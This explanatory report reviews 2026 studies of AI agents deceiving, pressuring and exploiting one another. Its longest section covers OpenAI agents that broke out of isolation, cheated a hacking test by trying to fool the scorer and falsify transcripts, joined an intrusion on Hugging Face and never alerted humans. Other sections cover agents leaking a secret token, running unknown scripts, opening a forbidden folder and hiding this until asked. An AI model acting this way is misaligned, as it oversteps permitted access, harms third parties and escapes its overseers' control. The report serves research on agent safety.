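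Anthropic's test of August 2026, described at the start, gave an agent four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Anthropic compared Claude models with two simple policies. The first averages all the reports, and the second stops using a scout's reports once two other scouts have contradicted it. Suppose the agent has to choose the faster of two routes. Traffic moves at 60 km/h on route A and 50 on route B. Two honest scouts report 60 for route A, but the liar reports 20. The average is about 47, so the first policy chooses route B. The second policy drops the liar's report and correctly chooses route A.

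It takes two other scouts to identify the liar, because a single contradiction shows only that one of the two scouts is wrong. The rule also depends on there being only one liar, since two liars who agreed on a story could get an honest scout excluded.

As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. If every decision was between two routes, guessing would be right half the time, so the Sonnet models had lost most of the benefit of having scouts. Across three kinds of task, newer models generally closed more of the performance gap between the trusting policy and one with perfect knowledge of who was lying.

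A scout that lies rarely may be harder to deal with than one that lies constantly. If a scout lies in a share *r* of its reports, and two others cover the same fact in a share *c* of cases, the chance of exposing it within *n* reports is

1 − (1 − *rc*)ⁿ

With *c* at one half and ten reports, a scout that lies 80% of the time is almost certain to be exposed, while one that lies 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of escaping. A liar would do better by telling the truth until an important decision came up. Anthropic's scouts couldn't do this because they followed a script. The test therefore measures how well an agent handles an unreliable source, which is easier than handling an opponent trying to keep its trust.

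Anthropic never told the agents that a source might be unreliable. It concludes that the models understand in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but don't tend to act on this unless prompted. A one-sentence warning would be a good test of that conclusion. If the Sonnet models then did nearly as well as Mythos 5, they already had the ability to find the liar and weren't using it. If they still did badly, they probably couldn't keep track of the contradictions.

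### Why more suspicion isn't enough

Anthropic points out that making agents more suspicious, the obvious remedy, also makes them more likely to dismiss an honest peer that holds the decisive fact, as in the hidden-profile tasks described earlier.

An agent can partly escape this trade-off by checking whether others have seen the fact in dispute. The lying scout contradicts others about a fact they have also seen, such as the speed on route A, whereas the honest dissenter in a hidden profile usually adds a fact that the others don't have. The rule that exposes the scout wouldn't exclude the dissenter, as long as the agent applies it only to conflicting reports of the same fact and not to everyone who disagrees with the majority's conclusion.

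Anthropic's own results suggest the trade-off isn't fixed. Mythos 5 did better than the other models both at resisting the liar and at hidden profiles. If it had simply been more suspicious, it would probably have done worse at hidden profiles. It was apparently better at telling good information from bad, which helps with both.

How much trust is reasonable also depends on what the agent stands to lose. Suppose that acting on a peer's word gains *G* if the peer is honest and loses *L* if it isn't. Trusting the peer is worthwhile when the chance that it is honest is greater than

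*L*/(*G* + *L*)

If one scout in four lies in 40% of its reports, then 10% of all reports are false. An agent that doesn't know which scout is lying should still act on an uncontradicted report about a route, because the possible gain and loss are similar and the report needs only a 50% chance of being true. But if a leaked password would do 20 times as much harm as a peer's help would do good, the agent should share the password only with a peer that has at least a 95% chance of being honest, so 90% isn't enough.

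### A secret in return for help

TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a preliminary experiment that researchers at AE Studio ran in late 2026. Nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding a secret token, which works like a password. The solution was available on a forum with 24 other agents, but to get it, an agent first had to hand over the token and run an unfamiliar set-up script.

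Agents gave away the token in 15% of 181 trials with this forum and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary help forums, they gave away the token in 2% of trials and never ran the script.

AE Studio attributes the difference to pressure from the swarm. A simpler explanation is that the agents needed help and those on the forum demanded something in return. A single helper that made the same demand might have been just as effective. Running the experiment with one agent on the forum instead of 24 would show whether the number of agents matters.

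GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaking. If those 50 trials were among the 181, the other models leaked the token about 21% of the time. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers included. TechRadar reports that cheaper models leaked more, but the researchers tested too few models to separate the effect of price from that of other differences, such as safety training or the ability to fix the service without help.

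Pressure from the agents' own operator also made them easier to exploit. When warned that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, 34% of agents ran the script, compared with 19% without the warning. A threat meant to make an agent work harder could therefore also make it more willing to accept a bad offer.

Few agents told their users what they had done. Only 8 of the 43 agents that gave away the token mentioned it unprompted, but all 43 admitted it when asked. In the 117 cases where an agent ran the script, it volunteered this in 15 and admitted it when asked in 109. These counts don't match the main results, since 15% and 24% of 181 trials are only about 27 and 43 cases. Either the counts include other runs or some of the figures are wrong. The gap between volunteering and admitting is large enough that it is probably real, and it suggests that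 operators should routinely ask agents what they have shared.

The study used only one task and one kind of secret, but *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) reports a similar result. It simulated a month on a social network with thousands of agents and found that agents violated privacy more in multi-turn social exchanges than in single-turn tests. A model that protects a secret when one person asks for it once may therefore be less reliable among other agents.

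Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, advises people to assume that outsiders can reach anything a model has access to. If an agent never holds a token, others can't persuade the agent to reveal it.

### Teammates who break a rule

An agent can also lead others astray without asking them for anything. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes an experiment at the security company Check Point. An agent on a finance team had to write a report that required a file in a folder it was forbidden to open. The right response was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read messages from ten teammates on a shared board. The researchers scripted all ten teammates, so they could change one thing at a time and run each version hundreds of times.

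The agent opened the folder less often when teammates argued for opening it. It did so in 33% of runs without any such argument, and in between 9% and 17% when teammates claimed that the restriction no longer applied, weighed the costs and benefits, or asked the agent to return an earlier favour.

The agent responded very differently to seeing teammates change their minds. With no such reversals on the board, it opened the folder in 44% of runs, and with eight, in 98%. (The two baselines differ because they come from separate series of runs.)

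The agent may have treated open persuasion as a warning sign and its teammates' conduct as ordinary information about what was acceptable. That would be imitation, but it could also have inferred that nobody enforced the rule, or that there was no other way to finish the report. A version in which eight teammates reversed themselves about an unrelated rule would help separate these explanations. If the agent still opened the folder more often, it would probably be responding to a general impression that rules didn't matter.

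In more than 400 violations, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason, so a monitor that searched its explanations for signs of peer pressure would have missed the influence.

Check Point sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in findings like these. It tested a single model, which Laurmaa describes only as a leading one, and tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents break rules at work. They are better evidence of which kinds of influence matter, because the researchers changed only the messages.

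The favour that failed in this experiment closely resembles the bargain that sometimes worked in AE Studio's. One difference is that Laurmaa's teammate had already given its help, so the agent lost nothing by refusing, while AE Studio's agents still needed the solution. If this explains the results, an exploiter would do better to withhold help than to build goodwill, at least with agents like these.

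### Can a group recover?

The scouts and teammates in these experiments followed scripts, but in Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), some agents became dishonest on their own. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures with a message board, a shared library and private messages. Within an hour, some had found a way to get credit for problems they hadn't solved, and it spread through the group as they shared it in the library and messages.

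Cheating left fewer open problems for the other agents. As the problems ran out, some agents began to resist the cheating without any person telling them to. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the checking software.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the objectors lacked the tools to stop the cheating, even though the group could detect it. This is a case study of a single swarm, so it is unclear how often a group would produce such objectors.

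The DeepMind researchers warn against cutting off communication in such cases. The agents had used the same channels to spread the cheat and to expose it, and the researchers argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones. They recommend channels that people can audit, rules that the agents help to choose, and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Their experiment doesn't show whether such rules would have worked.

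A few dependable cooperators might also help. *SODE* (2026) cites earlier work in which "resilient cooperators" limited the collapse in cooperation that often comes near the end of a repeated game. It describes a similar test with groups of five language-model agents, of which none, two or all are resilient cooperators. Partners are anonymous, so agents can't avoid those who exploited them before, and any cooperation that survives can't depend on personal reputations. The reverse case, a selfish agent among cooperators, resembles the greedy newcomer in GovSim, whose arrival lowered catches but had no clear effect on whether the group survived.

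### Reputation

A shared record of past behaviour would protect strangers from an exploiter. If the other 19 strangers in the first example could see that the exploiter had defected in its first game, they could defect too. The exploiter would then earn 5 + 19 = 24 points instead of 100, the same as it would against one lasting partner.

This works only if agents can't escape a bad record. Anyone can start a fresh copy of an agent under a new name, whereas a person who changes their name can still be recognized by their face and history. Anthropic points out that agents currently have "no reputation to lose". A group could protect itself by trusting newcomers less, but that would also disadvantage the honest ones.

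Agents can also exploit another agent's good reputation by impersonating it. According to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), agents in the Hugging Face incident began digitally signing their messages after one of them posted under another's name, but at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

Even an accurate record can do harm if agents respond to it badly. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that language-model agents became less inclined to cooperate when they could recall more past interactions. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 200 points a round, mutual defection 100, and defecting against a cooperator 300. Each round counts 99% as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.99). Against a partner that never forgives a defection, permanent cooperation is therefore worth 200/0.01 = 20,000 points, while permanent defection is worth 300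 + 99 × 100 = 10,200. A self-interested agent with such a partner should cooperate, however much it remembers.

One possible reason for the decline is that agents with a longer memory keep responding to old grievances. In an extreme case, GPT-4 kept defecting after its partner defected once. An exploiter could take advantage of such agents by provoking one dispute and letting them continue it. A record that gave more weight to recent behaviour might reduce the problem, but it would also let an exploiter recover its reputation sooner.

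### Exclusion and penalties

In a group, refusing to cooperate with an exploiter can hurt everyone else. *The Memory Curse* also uses a public goods game, in which each of three players gets 1 point per round and can keep it or put it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally.

| Players who contribute | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | – |
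| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 |

If one player free-rides, a second can retaliate by keeping its own point. This lowers the free-rider's payoff by half a point, but it lowers the remaining contributor's by just as much. Excluding the free-rider penalizes only the free-rider. The two contributors then share a pool of 3 points and get 1.5 each, as much as when all three contributed, while the excluded player keeps only its own point.

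The free-rider can be one of the group's own members. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length became free-riders in public goods games. It also reviews experiments with people, whose contributions typically start high and then decline. In these experiments, researchers tried to sustain contributions with penalties and rewards. A penalty of more than half a point would remove the gain from free-riding here. But if imposing it reduces the punisher's own payoff, each contributor would rather leave the punishing to someone else.

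Exclusion is also risky when the evidence is poor. Suppose that 5 agents in 100 are exploiters, and that a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest agents. On average, it will flag 4.5 exploiters and 4.75 honest agents, so more than half of the excluded agents will be innocent. This is a good reason for the increasing penalties that the DeepMind researchers favour, because an honest agent flagged once can continue working, while an exploiter will soon be flagged again.

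Contracts avoid some of these problems because agents agree on the penalty in advance, and contracts were the most effective remedy in the comparison based on CoopEval. But in those games, the software that enforced the contract could see every move. If an enforcer detects a lie with probability *q*, a penalty *F* deters a lie worth *G* only when *qF* is greater than *G*, so no penalty is large enough if nobody can ever check the claim. If a lie gains 2 points and is detected 40% of the time, the penalty must be more than 5 points.

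## What did agents do when they met outside a planned experiment?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages and organised a joint effort to cheat on a test. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them also went outside their task to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most agents shared their discoveries freely, and some risked their own scores to learn something that only others could use. The reasons for this sharing and risk-taking are still in dispute.

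OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and invited outside investigators to study how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents their findings, based on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board. Of the investigators, Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

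### How the agents found each other

OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. But they all got software packages from the same server, where any agent could create folders that the others could see.

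Late on 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents on the server, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same way.

Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

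Training had probably also made the July agents more likely to think of building a message board. In May, during a training run, an agent that couldn't get a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI trained the research model while that earlier board existed, and its review found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. A fresh server on 6 July erased the old messages, so the July agents had to build a new board.

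### Names, mailboxes and rules

Agents mostly named themselves after their tasks. The agent that founded the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to attack and the flaw's number. Names mattered because agents wanted to reply to each other and find others with the same task, whom they called "exact duplicates". Wijk and colleagues could trace almost any message to its author, and found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

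The digital signatures came late, first appearing on 13 July. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the agent that had first claimed the name, but gave no reason to trust that agent.

Agents invented personal mailboxes at least twice. One created a mailbox folder on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first. This looks like correlated choice, since similar agents faced the same overcrowded board. The idea then spread through imitation. About eight hours after the second invention, an agent looked at another's mailbox and decided to do the same, because its own folder would be easier to read than the whole board.

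The agents also developed rules for shared files and machines. An agent could own a file, use HOLD to tell others to wait, and use VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a file disappeared while the only agent allowed to write it was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

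At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

A veto could also stop an agent from causing harm. One agent found a way to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission to do it. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. But the agents treated the board as the authority and didn't consult people. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did.

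### How some agents became leaders

The most influential early leader had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget. It arrived about ten hours after the board opened and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them and, because the newcomer could run for longer, left the research to it.

The newcomer then assigned work to others, sending about 20% of all assignments on 9 July and about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Many recipients passed on parts of their work. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

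Most of the agents' work went into fooling the scorer, the software that would mark the test. They had already worked out how the test generated its flags, so any agent could calculate its own. But they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a calculated flag. Some therefore tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to falsify transcripts or interfere with the scorer. Much of this cooperation was unnecessary, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts and an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

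According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), David Rein, a METR staff member who didn't work on the investigation, called the agents a "complex mini-society". They had leaders, customs and teams, but only about one in twenty of the messages that the investigators could classify were explicit coordination. More than half shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests. The agents also understood very terse messages without explanation, which Wijk and colleagues think may be because similar models were working on similar tasks.

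### Joining the attack

Agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. On 10 July, one found working credentials and posted them to the board. The next morning, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and another agent reproduced the method. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. JAN183411, an agent that later ran its own commands on the servers, became a leader of the attack and assigned parts of it to other agents.

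The investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or division of labour | 25 |
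| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help peers, the group or return a favour | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined at least partly for their own benefit, so altruism isn't needed to explain why they took part. The agents also weren't rivals, since one agent passing didn't prevent another from passing.

Conformity probably also contributed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Check Point's agent, described earlier, never gave its teammates' behaviour as a reason. At least one agent on the board refused to join what it recognised as malicious activity, but such refusals were rare.

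### Agents that risked their own scores

Some of the group's experiments could only harm the agent that ran them. Agents stopped running once they submitted their answers, so they couldn't see how the scorer worked. An agent called 49903 proposed that an agent could set up a script, or "trip-wire", before submitting, which would detect the scorer and report to the board. The report would arrive too late to help the agent that set it up, and a faulty script could make that agent fail.

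Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July, and a few trip-wires worked. One agent called setting up the script altruistic, noting that it would never see the result. Agent 49903 itself planned a more ambitious version, then deleted its trip-wire minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too high.

Later experiments depended more on recruitment. The early leader assigned agents to find volunteers who had little budget left. One recruit, URI23816B, set up a trip-wire with help from about half a dozen others. The trip-wire revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used that information to improve their own trip-wires.

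Recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure. An agent called KAM1196A had promised to disable its own target program to test whether an easier version would replace it. It reasoned "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay the test by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A decided to go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it disabled the program.

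The volunteers often believed they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. One such agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its chance. After others urged it on, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The scorer didn't actually check transcripts, so an agent that sacrificed itself could give up a pass it didn't know it could get, but its motive has to be judged by what it believed.

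### Why would an agent give up its reward?

Reciprocity explains little of this, because an agent that was about to stop running couldn't be repaid. Wijk and colleagues found some explicit trades but describe them as a very small share of the activity. The other main explanations differ in when they predict that an agent will take a risk for others:

| Explanation | Nobody asks | The board requests a clearly useless test | The others run on a different model |
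|---|---|---|---|
| General inclination to help peers | Takes the risk | Refuses | Takes the risk |
| Training that rewards the group's result | Takes the risk if the group gains enough | Refuses | Takes the risk if they seem to be on its team |
| Following the board's instructions | Does nothing | Obeys | Obeys |
| Shared sense of self among copies | Takes the risk | Refuses | Does nothing |
| Reasoning that like agents choose alike | Takes the risk if it favours this as a policy for all | Refuses | Takes the risk only if they reason alike |

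#### Helpfulness and training

The investigators say the agents were generally inclined to help "peers", a word the agents often used themselves. The early trip-wires support this, since agents set them up without being assigned to. The controlled tests described earlier also found apparent regard for other agents. The investigators' description doesn't explain where the inclination comes from.

Training is a plausible source of this cooperation. OpenAI says it trained the research model for persistence and "multiagent collaboration", among other things. Its frontier models learn to start subagents, divide work and exchange information through an official tool, and OpenAI believes that agents extended this behaviour to unofficial channels. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training agents to collaborate in certain cases could explain why they accepted requests from the board, but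 the investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

How training divides the reward affects whether agents learn to take risks for the group. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and running an experiment would reduce that to zero but raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The group would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain 0.3. Training would reinforce running the experiment if every agent received the group's total score, but discourage it if each agent received only its own.

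Another possibility is that training rewarded subagents for their leader's success. A subagent usually has no score of its own to lose, and often does well by following instructions without knowing how its work fits into the whole. An agent trained this way might treat a coordinator on the board as its leader and give up its score because the request looked like an ordinary assignment. OpenAI removed some details about the research model's training from the investigators' report, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

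#### Instructions and pressure

The largest sacrifices fit the instruction-following explanation best, since they usually came after requests, explicit approval or repeated urging. i24NEWS's *وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي يتعلمون التضحية بأنفسهم* reports a related hypothesis from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, that models trained to be helpful and agreeable may give in when other agents keep pressing them. His other two hypotheses are that models learned self-sacrifice from human writing about solidarity, and that training rewarded them for shared goals.

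But obedience can't explain everything. Nobody assigned the first trip-wires, agents sometimes vetoed each other's plans, and 49903 withdrew from its own experiment after weighing the risks. Several agents also weighed the benefit to the group against their own remaining chances, which an agent that simply obeyed would not need to do.

#### Copies and a common self

The agents may have seen each other as parts of one self, since about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same research model. The founder's readiness to hand its work to an agent with the same task fits this idea. But the founder would also have had good reason to hand its work to any capable agent with the same task and more time.

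The agents' frequent use of "we" is weak evidence, because they used it even when writing about their own work. One agent weighed a benefit "for team" against losing "our chance", so "our" meant its own. That agent could distinguish its interests from the group's and still decided to sacrifice its own.

Copies could also sacrifice themselves without sharing a sense of self, if each reasoned that the others would choose as it did. Suppose the 301 agents in the example above all agree to volunteer if chosen, before anyone knows who will run the experiment. Each has a 1 in 301 chance of losing 5 percentage points, an expected loss of about 0.017 points, and an expected gain of about 0.1 points from another agent's sacrifice. Every agent therefore expects to do better by agreeing.

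Once an agent knows it is the volunteer, though, it can only lose, because it will have stopped running before its copies' later choices could help it. A self-interested agent would therefore go ahead only if it kept to the policy it would have chosen beforehand. Some models in earlier experiments cooperated when told that their partner was similar, but they could still benefit from the partner's choice. No agent clearly argues for keeping to such a policy in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote. KAM1196A appealed to "continuity and fairness", but it may only have meant keeping its promise.

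The evidence so far best supports a combination of causes. Collaboration training probably made agents help each other by default, and pressure from recruiters then led some to accept larger risks, especially those that thought they had already failed. There is less evidence that a shared self or reasoning from similarity was a cause.

### What the records can show without a control group

The records are good evidence that agents influenced each other, because the investigators could often identify who wrote a message, who read it and what the reader did next. Hundreds of agents used the same stolen credentials or copied code from the board, which can't be explained only by similar agents independently making the same choices. The trip-wires also yielded information that no agent could have obtained alone, because each agent had to stop before the scorer ran.

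The records are much weaker evidence of how cooperative these models generally are. OpenAI selected nearly all the transcripts because they contained signs that the agent had used the board or taken part in the intrusion. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them. Some of the rest may have seen the board and ignored it, but many probably never found it. Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part, possibly only because they had more time to find the board.

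The analysis also depended heavily on AI. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made errors and often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about. They warn that this may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They noticed no deliberate lies by the model, but aren't confident they would have caught them. The message counts are more reliable than the accounts of motive because they came from simple text searches, although AI wrote most of those searches.

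In one comparison after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the software and instructions from its commercial coding product. Their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary tests. This suggests that the setting greatly affected hacking, but it doesn't show whether the agents would also have been less willing to help each other.

Researchers could test the explanations for sacrifice by giving agents the same impossible tasks and a board with scripted messages. They could vary whether anyone asked for help, how much the result would benefit others, and which model those others claimed to be. They could also compare one model before and after collaboration training. Giving some agents a private board would show how many tried to communicate before receiving any reply.

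Outsiders can't run these tests on the research model because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted access to it. They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but it made up only about 5% of the agents in the attack. It too has learned to collaborate with other agents, so it couldn't serve as the untrained comparison.
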